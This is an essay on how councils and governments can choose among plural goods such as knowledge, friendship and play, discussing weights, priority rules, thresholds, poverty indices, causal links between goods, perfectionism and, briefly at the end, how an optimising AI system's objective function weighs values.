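The right weights may also depend on what is being assessed. In *Dimensions of Value*, Hedden and Muñoz discuss the suggestion that simplicity might count for more in a theory of physics than in a theory of ecology. Similarly, play might count for more in a programme for children than in one for pensioners. Hedden and Muñoz recommend looking for a deeper value that would explain such a difference before concluding that weights vary with the subject. Perhaps play matters more for children because they learn so much through it, in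 which case some of the extra weight belongs to learning.

But the council doesn't always need exact weights. A comes first whenever knowledge has more than a third of the weight and play has less than a third. Councillors who agree on that can choose the evening classes while still disagreeing about everything else. If they can't agree on that, publishing the calculation at least shows voters which judgement decided the matter, which a single total would hide.

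### Strict priority

The council could avoid exchange rates by ranking the goods by importance and using each one only to break ties on those above it. It would then choose A if knowledge comes first, B if friendship does, and C if play does. In Arrow's terms, this gives up condition 4.

The problem with strict priority is that any gain in the top good, however small, justifies any loss in the others. If knowledge has strict priority, the council must prefer a programme that scores 3.01 for knowledge and 0 for the other two goods to the evening classes, which score 3 for knowledge and 2 and 1 for the others.

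Something similar happened in the Netherlands, though it involved the values of public administration rather than perfectionist goods. According to de Graaf's *Value-Based Governance*, a gang had encouraged people in Bulgaria to register at Dutch addresses and claim benefits they weren't entitled to. After a public outcry, the government introduced a law requiring claimants who made any mistake to repay the whole benefit, with no exception for hardship. Between 2013 and 2019, the authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraudulent childcare claims. Many had to pay back tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their jobs.

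In 2014, one official circulated the files of families the policy had hurt. The team leader consulted lawyers, who said that everything complied with the law. One would expect this from a priority rule, since nothing in the rule allowed for the harm the official had noticed. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

Giving one demand priority is safer when officials can fully satisfy it. Rawls gave basic liberties priority over economic gains, and he thought such an ordering was workable only if the earlier principles made limited and definite demands. A council can finish installing fire exits before it considers the decor, but there will always be more it could do to prevent fraud or promote knowledge.

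### Minimum levels

A policy could require only a minimum of each good. De Graaf mentions this approach, calling it "floors", and Nussbaum's ten thresholds have the same structure.

All three programmes pass if the council sets a minimum of 1 for every good, but none passes if the minimum is 2. A minimum of 2 for knowledge alone rules out the neighbourhood club but leaves both the classes and the museum. So minimum levels narrow the options at best, and sometimes rule out all of them.

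An empty list can still be useful if the council has time to look for other proposals. Someone might suggest holding the evening classes at the neighbourhood club and adding a games night, a plan that scores 2, 2 and 2. Kerala's free school meals were this kind of solution. But if the council has to spend the money by Friday, it needs a second rule.

A minimum also makes small differences near the line very important and differences elsewhere unimportant. If the minimum for friendship is 2, a programme that scores 1.9 fails, one that scores 2 passes, and one that scores 3 gets no extra credit. This is defensible when the line marks something that matters, such as having enough to eat. It is harder to defend for friendship or play, where nothing much seems to change at any particular point.

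### An official index

The global Multidimensional Poverty Index combines minimum levels with weights. Researchers at Oxford and the United Nations Development Programme have published it since 2010, using a method developed by the economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster. It gives health, education and living standards a weight of one third each. Health and education have two indicators each, so each indicator has a weight of one sixth. Living standards have six indicators (cooking fuel, sanitation, drinking water, electricity, housing and household assets), each with a weight of one eighteenth.

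To calculate the index, researchers first check whether a household falls below a minimum on each indicator. For example, a household counts as deprived in years of schooling if no member old enough to have completed six years of school has done so. They then add up the weights of the household's deprivations, and everyone in it counts as poor if the total is at least one third. The index for a country is the proportion of people who are poor multiplied by their average total. If 40% of people are poor and their average total is 0.5, the index is 0.2.

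The equal weights follow the practice of the UN's older Human Development Index. Alkire and her colleagues also argued that the three areas are of roughly equal importance, and that equal weights make the result easier to interpret. The claim about importance is a value judgement and ease of interpretation is a matter of convenience, and neither comes from the data.

Suppose health had a weight of one half and the other two areas had a quarter each. Different households would then count as poor.

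| Household's deprivations | Total with equal weights | Total with more weight on health |
|---|---|---|
| Nutrition, cooking fuel and sanitation | 5/18, not poor | 1/3, poor |
| All six living-standards indicators | 1/3, poor | 1/4, not poor |

Alkire and the economist Maria Emma Santos tested weights like these by giving each of the three areas half the weight in turn, and most comparisons between countries came out the same. This doesn't show that equal weights are correct, because countries with many malnourished children also tend to have poor schools and bad sanitation, so they do badly whichever area counts most. Weights matter less when goods rise and fall together than they do in choosing among the council's three programmes, each of which gives up one good for another.

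Weights also matter more when a government uses the index to decide how to treat a particular family. If it helps only households that count as poor, a change of weights takes help away from one of the two families in the table and gives it to the other.

The index allows some deprivations to outweigh others, which Nussbaum's theory does not. A household whose only deprivation is malnutrition scores one sixth, so it isn't poor according to the index. Nussbaum would say that its members still have an urgent claim. A government could use the index to see where deprivations accumulate and also accept that claim, as long as it doesn't take "not poor" to mean that nothing is wrong.

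### When is one programme clearly better?

The least controversial rule is to reject a programme if another is better on one good and at least as good on the rest. Even this rule has critics. Hedden and Muñoz call the underlying principle Strong Pareto, and defend it against an objection from Ruth Chang that more of a good thing can upset a balance. They imagine a life with 50 units of pleasure and 50 of meaning, and another with 100 of pleasure and the same amount of meaning. Chang thinks the second life might be worse because it has become lopsided. (She also suggests that adding a murder-mystery epilogue to *Pride and Prejudice* could increase its literary merit in one respect and still make it a worse novel.)

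Hedden and Muñoz reply that if a lack of balance makes a life worse, then balance is another dimension of value and needs its own score. They suggest −2 times the difference between the other two scores. The first life then has scores of 50, 50 and 0, and the second has 100, 50 and −100. Since the second life is now worse in one respect, Strong Pareto no longer implies that it is better overall.

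If balance isn't a dimension, they see no reason to think the second life is worse, since it is better in one way and worse in none. Balance could still matter indirectly, if Hurka is right that a good is worth more to someone who has little of it. But on this view, extra pleasure never makes a life worse.

They treat goods that people can have too much of in the same way. A latte needs the right ratio of milk to coffee, so the relevant dimension is how close it comes to that ratio, not the amount of milk.

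These replies protect the principle, but they make it harder to use. Hedden and Muñoz define a dimension as a genuine and distinct respect in which things can be good or bad, and that affects overall value. If an apparent improvement makes something worse overall, they can always look for a dimension that the critic left out. But an official who sees that one museum design is better for play and equal on knowledge and friendship can't conclude that it is better overall until she knows that her list of goods is complete.

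The wording of the rule matters too. People often state it as "better in one way and *not worse* in any other", which differs from "at least as good" if options can be incommensurable within a single dimension. Hedden and Muñoz illustrate the difference with a case they trace to Caspar Hare. In a version of it, three schemes would each affect the careers of three people. For each person, careers in philosophy and journalism are incommensurable, and "philosophy+" is philosophy with slightly better conditions.

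| Person | Scheme 1 | Scheme 2 | Scheme 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Journalism | Philosophy+ | Philosophy |
| Ben | Philosophy | Journalism | Philosophy+ |
| Cara | Philosophy+ | Philosophy | Journalism |

Scheme 1 is better than scheme 2 for Cara and not worse for Ana or Ben, whose careers under the two schemes are incommensurable. By the looser rule, scheme 1 is therefore better overall. By the same rule, scheme 2 is better than scheme 3 because it is better for Ana, and scheme 3 is better than scheme 1 because it is better for Ben. A government that rejected every scheme ranked below another would have none left.

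The stricter wording avoids the cycle. Scheme 1 isn't *at least as good* as scheme 2 for Ana, because journalism is neither better than philosophy+ nor equally good. Hedden and Muñoz conclude that incommensurability in one dimension counts against either option being better overall. The result is the same if the careers are on a par, since parity isn't equality either.

The council would face this problem if it looked more closely at its own scores. The evening classes might teach history while the museum teaches chemistry, and someone might doubt that either kind of knowledge is more valuable. Nobody would then know enough to justify a score of 3 for one and 2 for the other.

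With the correct wording, the rule is safe but rarely decides anything when there are many goods. If two programmes each had an even and independent chance of being better on each of ten goods, the chance of one being better on all ten would be only 1 in 512. In practice goods often rise together, as with the poverty figures, so the rule decides somewhat more often than that. It is still worth applying first, because it can remove a wasteful option before anyone argues about weights.

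### What governments do

Governments often manage without a formula for weighing values against each other. Thacher and Rein (2004), in *Managing value conflict in public policy*, describe three strategies other than striking a balance. A government may emphasise one value for a while and then another, which they call cycling. It may make different institutions responsible for different values, which De Graaf calls "firewalls", or compare a new case with similar past ones, which he calls "casuistry". De Graaf explains that Thacher and Rein arrived at the three strategies by studying policies on crime, retirement and refugees.

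In their example of crime policy, police departments have to control crime while keeping good relations with the people they police. Many alternate between the two goals. A department might begin by focusing entirely on fighting crime, with more stops and arrests. As resentment grows, local people may stop reporting crimes or appearing as witnesses, so the department turns to regaining their trust. If crime then rises, or people think it has, the department faces pressure to get tough again.

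A firewall would be a poor solution here. A separate body could investigate complaints, but the public also wants police officers themselves to think about liberty while they try to control crime. An officer deciding whether to break down a door can't leave concern for liberty to another department.

Officers therefore need to reason from cases as well. How much force is acceptable depends on the details of the encounter, and a police department can compare the encounter with earlier ones where most people think the officers used too much or too little. This lets officials consider both values at once, but it takes time, and an officer in the street may not know the facts that distinguish two cases.

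Cycling can carry gains from one phase into the next, so it need not be mere indecision. While a department concentrates on local relations, it may learn how to get help from residents, and it can keep using those methods when it turns back to crime. De Graaf calls this "spiralling" and warns that it can also go downwards. A department might lose its neighbourhood contacts during a tough period and have to start again from nothing.

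The council could also rotate the programmes, funding A this year, B next year and C the year after. If each programme delivers all its benefits within a year, each good gets 6 points over three years. The council would follow the same sequence if it replaced its programme each year with one that was better on most goods. So the cycle that stopped majority rule from ranking the programmes would still give a fairly sensible timetable. The timetable would be much less sensible if friendships at the club needed several years to form.

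The timetable need not reflect a judgement about how much the goods are worth relative to one another. An economist might object that the council made such a judgement when it gave each programme one year, because it thereby decided how much of each good to produce. But the council could have taken turns because that seemed fair to supporters of each programme, or because it had no reason to prefer any particular set of weights. Thacher and Rein similarly conclude that a policy choice can be rational even if nobody has treated the values as commensurable.

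They claim only that each strategy can be rational in some institutional contexts, and governments using any of them can still make bad decisions. Firewalls help ensure that every value has a defender, so the education department would argue for the classes and the leisure department for the museum. But somebody still has to divide the money between the departments, which raises the original problem again. Comparing a new case with earlier ones helps only if the council judged the earlier ones well.

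Stewart (2006), in *Value conflict and policy change*, adds three more strategies. A government may let policies based on different values exist side by side, shift its emphasis in small steps, or favour one value. De Graaf treats the Dutch benefits policy as an example of favouring one value. Small steps may be the most useful when officials know little about a programme's effects, since they can stop before much has gone wrong.

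### Rules and deliberation

Courts face the same problem when two people's interests are incommensurable, and they sometimes rely on a fixed rule. Grant (2014), in *Judging Without Scales*, discusses the British case of Natallie Evans, who created embryos with her partner through IVF before doctors removed her ovaries, which had pre-cancerous tumours. The couple separated and he withdrew his consent, which the law allowed either of them to do until the embryos were implanted. Without the embryos, Evans could not have a child who was genetically hers.

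The European Court of Human Rights upheld the law. The majority thought that a clear rule would promote legal certainty and avoid the arbitrariness of weighing "entirely incommensurable" interests case by case. It didn't say that his interest outweighed hers. The dissenting judges thought the interests could be compared and that hers weighed more.

Grant asks why the court didn't apply the same reasoning to the many other cases where judges balance interests that look just as hard to compare. The need for a clear rule also can't by itself explain why Parliament should have chosen this one, because a law that made consent final as soon as the embryos were created would have been just as clear, and Evans would have won. Once a rule is in force, though, people can plan around it, which gives officials a new reason to follow it. That is a good reason for a council to publish its criteria before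 it sees the proposals, even if other criteria would have been equally defensible.

Bourke (2011), in *The Politics of Incommensurability*, argues that choices of this kind support democratic deliberation. Value pluralists often try to justify a political system by giving priority to some value, such as liberty, but Bourke thinks incommensurability undermines any such priority. He proposes that citizens argue over what to do within a framework of basic rights, drawing on the details of the situation. They might be able to explain, for example, that they chose the club because the town's last pub has just closed, even if they have no general view about how friendship compares with knowledge.

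Arrow's theorem still applies after deliberation. If the citizens keep the same three rankings, a vote will still cycle. But talking may change some of the rankings, or lead someone to propose holding the classes at the club. Deliberation also gives people who lose a reason for the decision, which they don't get if the winner depended on who set the order of the votes.

### Promoting and respecting

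Choosing the evening classes doesn't make play worthless, so the council still needs some attitude towards it. Chappell, a natural law theorist, argues that an agent who aims at several goods must promote some of them and respect the others. An agent can't promote every good at once, but if she were indifferent to the goods she isn't currently promoting, it would be hard to say that she was aiming at them at all. Respecting a good means not acting against it, which she can do for any number of goods at the same time.

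The distinction fits ordinary life well. A surgeon who spends her day promoting health does nothing for music, but she doesn't damage it either. The distinction also gives the council a usable test. The council respects play if it funds the evening classes and leaves the playground alone, but not if it builds the classrooms on the playground. A council using a scoring rule could miss this difference, because the rule counts a lost point of play the same as a point the council never provided.

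The word "must" is harder to justify. Someone who believes in a correct set of weights can promote the weighted total, which includes every good, and needs no separate attitude of respect. So the argument works only if there is no such total. Even then, an agent who promotes each good in turn is not indifferent to the goods she is not yet promoting. She might demolish the playground this year because she plans to build a better one next year.

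Finnis holds the stricter view that it is always wrong to choose directly against a basic good. He argues that since the goods are incommensurable, no calculation could show that the benefits of damaging one outweigh the harm. This is true, but no calculation could show that the harm outweighs the benefits either. To justify the prohibition, Finnis needs a further reason to think that damaging a good is worse than failing to promote one.

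There may be such a reason when the harm falls on particular people. A council wrongs someone if it evicts a family to make room for a library, but usually wrongs no one if it never builds the library. That reason comes from what people owe one another, so it would apply even if there were only one good.

It is also often unclear what counts as acting against a good. Suppose the council pays for the classes by closing a youth club that it has funded for twenty years. The council has damaged friendship if we compare the town with how it was last year, but has only stopped promoting friendship if we compare it with a town that never had a youth club. Chappell's distinction needs a baseline to separate the two, and a government that already pays for schools, parks and clinics can rarely find a neutral one.

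Sometimes every option damages some good. The parents in Gujarat harm their child's education if they send her to work, and may harm her health if they don't. A rule never to act against a good can't tell them what to do, unless one of these harms counts only as failing to promote a good. The distinction between acting against a good and failing to promote it would make little difference to the child. It is more useful to the council, which can usually choose a different site for its classrooms.

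## What happens when promoting one good changes the others?

The council's scores measure how each programme affects knowledge, friendship and play, but not how those goods affect one another. People with friends in the town are more likely to keep coming to the evening classes, but those who gain qualifications there may move away for better jobs and leave their friends behind. If the council ignores these effects, even a sensible programme can have results it didn't expect.

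In these examples, goods cause changes in one another, but they can also compete for the same means. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher gave the example of designing a perfect car. Buyers want speed, safety and low running costs, but nobody wants a very safe car that can only go two miles an hour. Rescher thought desirable features generally compete like this, which makes perfection unattainable. The goods in a person's life compete for her time, since she can't spend the same evening at both the museum and the club.

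Some goods are also lost when people pursue or impose them directly. A guest who treats a party as a chance to acquire friends may put everyone off, and a government that ordered neighbours to be friends would at most make them polite to each other.

These problems need different remedies. More money eases the competition between the classes and the club, because the council can then run both. It won't stop qualified people from leaving, so the council may have to support friendship in some other way at the same time. If the club fails because people dislike being organised, spending more on it could make things worse.

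### Two goods and two budgets

A small model shows how causal effects change the cost of a policy. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be the changes in the town's knowledge and friendship from today's levels. The council spends *u*₁ on classes and *u*₂ on the club.

*x*₁ = *u*₁ + 0.5*x*₂

*x*₂ = *u*₂ − 0.5*x*₁

Each extra point of friendship adds half a point of knowledge, but each extra point of knowledge reduces friendship by half a point. Solving the two equations gives *x*₁ = 0.8*u*₁ + 0.4*u*₂ and *x*₂ = 0.8*u*₂ − 0.4*u*₁.

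Suppose the council wants to raise knowledge by 4.

| Spending on classes | Spending on the club | Change in knowledge | Change in friendship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 3.2 | −1.6 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 8 |

An official who ignores friendship will budget 4 for the classes and fall short, because the loss of friendship reduces what people learn. If the council uses only the classes, it has to spend 5, and friendship falls by 2. To keep friendship at today's level, it must spend 2 on the club, but the classes then cost only 4. Protecting friendship therefore raises total spending by 1, from 5 to 6.

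If the council can fund only the classes, friendship always falls by half as much as knowledge rises, so the council can choose a target for one of the two goods but not both. The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen stated the general rule in the early 1950s that a government that wants to hit several fixed targets needs at least as many independent instruments as targets. If it has too few, it usually can't hit them all, and if it has too many, more than one combination would work. A second evening class wouldn't count as an independent instrument if it affected knowledge and friendship in the same proportions as the first.

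The rule doesn't assign each target its own instrument. In the model, the council must spend *x*₁ − 0.5*x*₂ on classes and *x*₂ + 0.5*x*₁ on the club, so both budgets depend on both targets. If the council raises its knowledge target by 1, it must spend half a unit more on the *club* to keep friendship where it was.

Even with enough instruments, the council may not have enough money. With a total budget of 5 and friendship held at 0, it can add at most about 3.3 to knowledge.

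Tinbergen's rule fits economic targets such as an inflation rate better than human goods. A central bank may want inflation of exactly 2%, but few people would object if a town learned more than its council planned. If the targets are minimums, one instrument can sometimes meet several. For example, spending 10 on the club alone raises knowledge by the required 4 and friendship by 8, though it costs much more than the combined policy.

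### The theorem of the second best

Governments can rarely carry out every part of an ideal plan, and carrying out as much of it as possible can be a mistake. In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if one of the conditions for an optimum can't be met, it is in general no longer best to meet the others, even when that is still possible.

The encyclopedia entry *Theory of Second Best* uses the example of a monopoly. Under ideal conditions, every price should equal marginal cost, which is the cost of supplying one more unit. Suppose a railway has a monopoly and charges more than that. Some passengers will take the bus even though the train could carry them at a lower cost. Bus fares equal to marginal cost would follow the rule, but slightly higher fares might do more good by moving some of those passengers back to the train.

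The same thing can happen with human goods. Suppose the ideal school has small classes and lets pupils choose their own projects, and is worth 10. Ordinary lessons in large classes are worth 6. Projects in large classes are worth only 3, because the teacher can't help forty children with forty different projects. If the school can't afford small classes, introducing projects gives it one more feature of the ideal but lowers its value from 6 to 3.

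Schwarz, in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, asks whether Lipsey and Lancaster proved that getting as close as possible to an ideal isn't best. The answer depends on what "close" means. If it means having as many of the ideal's features as possible, the school example shows that the closest option isn't always best. If it means achieving as much of the ideal's value as possible, the closest option is best by definition.

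The theorem also applies only when the parts of an ideal interact. If projects added the same value whatever the class size, the school should introduce them anyway. So the theorem gives no general reason to abandon ideals and doesn't identify which parts to drop.

*The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* argues that the theorem of the second best matters for choosing principles as well as policies. Most people think it matters mainly for choosing the policies that put principles into practice. If the paper is right, state neutrality could be the correct principle for a society with a fair distribution of wealth and the wrong one for a society without it.

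### Disadvantages that spread

To use any of this, a government has to know which goods affect which. Wolff and de-Shalit (2007), in *Disadvantage*, looked for such links among "functionings", Amartya Sen's term for what a person manages to do or be. They call a disadvantage corrosive if it causes further disadvantages, and a functioning fertile if it brings about or protects others. They want governments to find both, so that the same people no longer do badly in every part of life.

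A corrosive disadvantage need not have a fertile opposite. Someone who lives in constant fear of assault may stop going out, lose touch with friends and give up a job, but being safe from assault doesn't by itself bring friends or work. Removing a cause may also fail to undo its effects. Wolff and de-Shalit give the example of someone run over by a steamroller, who would not be cured by having it reverse back over them.

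Wolff and de-Shalit use this distinction to interpret Susan Mayer's research on poor children in the United States, who weigh less at birth, do worse in tests and leave school early more often than other children. Mayer argued that once a family can meet its children's basic needs, extra money makes little difference to how they turn out. Wolff and de-Shalit reply that poverty could still have caused the harm, because a lack of money may be corrosive even if more money, above some minimum, is not fertile.

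Wolff and de-Shalit's main candidate for a fertile functioning is affiliation, which includes friendship and belonging to a community. In an Israeli study of people who were seventy in 1990, 61% of those who felt lonely had died by 2002, compared with 29% of the others. They also cite research in which white Americans with few social ties had twice the age-adjusted mortality of those with many. In Sweden, the difference was fourfold.

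These differences are large, but they are correlations. Illness can make people lonely by keeping them at home, and poverty can make people both lonely and ill. Adjusting for age rules out only one of the possible explanations.

The sociologist Eric Klinenberg's study of the 1995 Chicago heat wave, in which 739 people died, gives a better idea of how isolation might kill. Many elderly people living alone in high-crime areas stayed indoors with their windows shut because they were afraid, and some died of the heat. In equally poor neighbourhoods, visits from relatives and safe, air-conditioned shops and cafés helped people survive. Knowing the mechanism makes a causal explanation more credible, although a government can't work out from it how many lives another café would save.

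The residents also traded one good for another, risking their health to protect themselves against assault. Wolff and de-Shalit think that poor people often have to make such trades, which is one reason disadvantages accumulate.

They also interviewed disadvantaged people and those who work with them. A formerly homeless man said that he grew up poor in a London slum in the 1940s, where the neighbours helped one another. When the government demolished the slum and offered the residents new housing, the community broke up, and he said his family became unemployed and homeless as a result. This is one man's childhood memory, but it illustrates how a policy that aims only to improve housing could leave people worse housed.

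According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Wolff and de-Shalit conducted 98 interviews and chose open-ended questions over a uniform survey, so they didn't seek statistically significant results. Many interviewees thought affiliation helped people cope with everything else. Their experience makes this worth testing, but the interviews can't separate the effects of affiliation from those of health or temperament.

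Wolff and de-Shalit acknowledge that causation is hard to establish here, and that researchers sometimes reach opposite conclusions. For instance, one review found that children whose mothers worked did slightly worse at school, while Mayer thought the research showed a benefit. In *On Fertile Functionings* (2013), de-Shalit and Wolff describe the fertility of affiliation as something they had "speculated" about. A government could reasonably pay for community centres on this evidence, since they are cheap and people enjoy them anyway. Cutting spending on clinics in the hope that friendship would keep people healthy would be much riskier.

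### The Global Flourishing Study

The same difficulty arises in much larger surveys. *The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first round of a survey of 202,898 people in 22 countries. Its index averages answers to twelve questions, two each on happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security.

People in many developed countries reported comparatively high financial security but less meaning and poorer relationships. When the financial questions were excluded, Indonesia had the highest average score, at 8.47 out of 10, followed by Mexico at 8.19. The United Kingdom scored 6.88 and Japan 5.93. The average sense of meaning tended to be lower in countries with higher income per person.

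VanderWeele and colleagues explicitly decline to claim that getting richer makes life less meaningful. They suggest that a decline in religion in richer countries might explain much of why people there report less meaning, but say their data can't settle the matter. People in different countries may also use a ten-point scale differently.

A pattern among countries may not hold among the people in them. VanderWeele and colleagues pooled the results from all 22 countries and found that employees averaged 7.20 on the full index, while unemployed people looking for work averaged 6.51. The gap was 1.50 points in the United States and only 0.09 in Kenya. So a government that held back the economy to try to protect meaning could easily make its citizens worse off.

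Goods that seem closely related can also move in opposite directions. Adults who remembered childhood abuse scored 0.34 points lower on the index after adjustment for other childhood circumstances. They were less likely to report showing love and care for others, but more likely to volunteer and give to charity. VanderWeele and colleagues think the childhood results provide some evidence of causation. To explain away the link between abuse and the index, an unmeasured factor would have to be associated with both by a risk ratio of at least 1.74, beyond the adjusted factors. But the answers about childhood depend on memory, and unhappy adults may remember their childhoods differently.

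Following the same people over time helps to show which change came first. *Longitudinal associations of dispositional forgivingness with multidimensional well-being* (Cowden, Worthington and colleagues, 2026) used two rounds of the survey, by then covering 23 countries, to test whether people who tended to forgive others were doing better on 56 outcomes about a year later. Forgiving people did better on many of them, especially the psychological ones, but most of the differences were very small. The differences generally shrank further when the analysis adjusted more strictly for how people were doing at the start.

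Forgiveness, then, doesn't seem to increase other goods much within a year. Even the small differences could be misleading, because many people dropped out. Padgett, Cowden and colleagues (2026) report in *Cohort update* that 62% of participants answered the second survey, with rates ranging from 23.5% in Hong Kong to 90.5% in mainland China. If forgiving people who became unhappy were especially likely to drop out, forgiveness would look more beneficial than it is. Padgett and colleagues weight the answers to correct for this, but weighting can't correct for unrecorded causes of dropping out.

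### Links among development goals

Governments face the same questions with the 17 Sustainable Development Goals, which United Nations members adopted in 2015 and which include ending poverty and acting on climate change. Researchers have tried to find out which goals help one another (synergies) and which conflict (trade-offs).

Most quantitative studies use correlations. *Methodological approaches on synergies and trade-offs within the 2030 Agenda* describes the usual procedure, in which researchers call a pair of goals a synergy if their correlation is above 0.5, a trade-off if it is below −0.5, and neutral if it is in between. Pairs with correlations of 0.51 and 0.49 therefore get different labels, although the evidence about them is practically identical.

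*Sustainable visions* reports that between 2000 and 2022, responsible consumption and climate action had strong negative correlations with all the other goals. This is a reason to worry about how countries have developed so far, but we can infer little from it about what would happen if a country cut its emissions. Rich countries tend to have good schools, good hospitals and high emissions, which would produce negative correlations even if cutting emissions did no harm to schools or hospitals.

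Averages over whole goals can also hide the links that matter for a particular decision. *A Network-Based Framework to Identify Synergies and Trade-offs among SDG Indicators* (2026) criticizes earlier work for this, because policies act on specific indicators. El fadel (2026), in *Synergies and Tradeoffs within the SDGs Interactions*, examined more than 5,000 possible pairs of indicators in the United Arab Emirates and classified 57.6% of the interactions as synergies and 42.4% as trade-offs. A minister planning a water project needs to know whether it will affect farming and by how much, which she can't learn from these percentages.

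In *Visualizing causal interactions across the 2030 Agenda*, Bazah Lamchanna and Sánchez Fuentes (2025) tested whether changes in some goals come before changes in others. They used data on 28 countries from 2000 to 2021 and grouped the goals under five headings: people, planet, prosperity, peace and partnership. Their test was for Granger causality, which holds when past values of one series improve predictions of another beyond what the other's own past can provide. In more than half of the scenarios they considered, changes under the other four headings preceded changes under "people". They concluded that protecting the environment must be a priority.

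That conclusion goes further than the test supports, because a test of prediction can't show what would happen if a government intervened. A falling barometer helps to predict a storm, but holding up the needle won't prevent the storm. The environment may still deserve priority.

In another method, people who know the local circumstances discuss each pair of goals and agree on a score from −3 to +3, and researchers then trace how the effects might spread. *Accelerating progress towards better public health and sustainable development in fragile settings* recommends this approach because the links between goals vary so much from place to place. Local experts may know that a new road will bring patients to a clinic, which no international correlation could show. But they may also share a mistaken belief about the road, which agreeing on a score won't correct.

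None of these studies tested what happens when a government deliberately changes one good for some people but not for comparable others. The council could do this on a small scale. If the club has more applicants than places, the council could allocate the places by lottery and later compare how applicants with and without places got on in the evening classes. This would give it a much better estimate of the 0.5 in the model, at least for its own town.

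### Can a state make people better?

Knowing the causal links between goods still isn't enough if imposing some goods destroys them. Kant held that nobody can have a duty to perfect other people, because a person's perfection depends on her setting her own ends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this does limit what others can do, but the limit is easy to overstate. A piano teacher can't practise for her pupil, but the pupil might never have learned to play without a teacher.

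A stronger claim is that an activity or relationship improves someone's life only if she endorses it, meaning that she sees value in it herself. Philosophers call this the endorsement constraint. The political philosopher Will Kymlicka used it to argue that a state should promote good lives indirectly:

1. An activity makes a person's life better only if she endorses it.
2. People whom the state pushes into an activity may take part without endorsing it.
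3. In that case, taking part does them no good, and it may keep them from activities they do value.

Kymlicka argues that the state should secure people's liberty and a fair share of resources, and leave them to work out with one another which ways of life are worthwhile. This is an argument about means, so someone could accept it and still think some lives are much better than others.

The first premise is most convincing for religious worship. A government could force unbelievers to attend church, but it is hard to see how they would benefit. Steven Wall objects that the constraint overgeneralises from cases like this. A man who sees no value in vaccination is still better off without measles, and a girl who hated her first-aid course still knows what to do when her brother is choking. Health and knowledge seem to need less endorsement than worship or friendship.

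How much the constraint rules out also depends on what counts as endorsement. The encyclopedia describes people with no opinion about art who visit a museum because the government gives them a tax break. If endorsement requires a positive belief in the value of art, the visit does them no good. If it requires only that they don't feel alienated from what they are doing, they may benefit. They may also start to care about art once they have seen some, in which case the tax break helped produce the endorsement.

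Hurka thinks the constraint is a serious objection to compelling people to do things but a much weaker one to forbidding worthless activities. If a state forbids one worthless option out of ten, people can still choose among the other nine by their own values, and nobody has to do anything they think pointless.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's answer was that living well means responding well to the challenge one's life presents, and that other people can't improve the challenge by simplifying it in advance. But this answer depends on a particular view of what makes a life good, and it isn't very plausible for the worst options. A woman who grew up in a town where nobody sold heroin doesn't seem to have faced an inferior challenge.

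Hurka's reply still leaves the state with a difficulty, because closing off a bad option doesn't determine what people will do instead, and they may choose something worse. If a council shuts a dreary bar, the customers might go to the club, or they might go home and drink alone.

Even subsidies may seem manipulative, apart from the low opinion of citizens that Quong saw in them. Jeremy Waldron argued that a state manipulates people when it deliberately changes the payoffs of their choices. George Sher replied that no government can avoid influencing people's preferences and incentives. A law that lets shops open on Sundays changes how easily people can go to church or have lunch with their families, even if its only purpose was to help shopkeepers. Sher's reply is a good answer to the charge of manipulation, since the influence exists either way, but it answers Quong less well, because a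 government that influences people by accident isn't expressing an opinion of them.

Governments may also be bad at promoting goods. The encyclopedia distinguishes local doubts, such as that a state would do more harm than good by promoting friendship directly, from the global claim that states can't competently promote any good. Most perfectionists share some of the local doubts. Simon Caney responded to the global claim by arguing that a state too incompetent to promote the good might also be too incompetent to enforce justice. This seems right about general incompetence, but friendship is a special case because it requires affection, which judges don't need in order to punish fraud.

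Kymlicka's proposal can also run into the problem of the second best. It relies on people discovering worthwhile lives by choosing freely with a fair share of resources. If the shares are very unfair, free choice may mostly preserve the pastimes of people with money. A state that can't make the shares fair might then do better to subsidise a poor town's brass band than not to intervene.

### Indirect or coordinated?

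The case for an indirect policy is strongest when a good depends on people's own choices and the state can secure something that reliably leads to it. Officials can't supply friendship, for example, but they can provide safe streets, places to meet and working hours that leave some evenings free.

For other goods, the indirect route may be slow or uncertain, so a council that wants adults to learn to read should hire someone to teach them. In the model, the council could raise knowledge by 4 without running any classes if it spent 10 on the club. But if each point of friendship adds only 0.1 points of knowledge instead of 0.5, the same 10 would raise knowledge by less than 1, while 5 spent directly on classes would raise it by nearly 4.8. An indirect policy depends much more on estimating the causal link correctly, and most of the evidence about such links is correlational.

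Direct policies need coordination when their side effects are large. Suppose an education department controls the classes and wants knowledge up by 4, while a leisure department controls the club and wants friendship to stay at 0. They adjust their budgets in turn. The education department starts by spending 5, and friendship falls by 2. The leisure department spends 2.5 to bring friendship back to 0, which also raises knowledge to 5, so the education department cuts its spending to 3.75. After a few more rounds, they settle close to 4 for the classes and 2 for the club, the budgets a single planner would have chosen at once.

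With stronger effects, the departments never settle. If both effects were 1.5 instead of 0.5, the education department would begin by spending 13, and the leisure department would respond by spending 19.5. Knowledge would then be so far above its target that the education department would close the classes. With the classes closed, friendship would be above its target too, so the leisure department would close the club, and both departments would be back where they started. A planner who considered both goods together could meet both targets by spending 4 on classes and 6 on the club.

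Few governments know the side effects of their policies precisely enough to calculate budgets like these. Often they only need to know that a serious side effect is likely and who could prevent it. When a government clears a slum, it can provide the new houses directly and let people who want to stay together move to the same street. The housing department has to ask who the neighbours are before it allocates the houses, but it doesn't have to arrange anyone's friendships.

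## How should an optimising AI system treat plural human values?

A council that knew exactly how its programmes affected one another could ask an AI system to set the budgets. It would first have to give the system an objective function, a rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome. The system would then search for the option with the highest number. Self-driving cars choose their paths in much the same way. According to Wang (2025), *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, the software scores possible paths for safety, comfort, progress and energy use, then adds up the weighted scores. Engineers set the weights by running test scenarios, and nobody claims that the weights express a defensible view about how to distribute risk.

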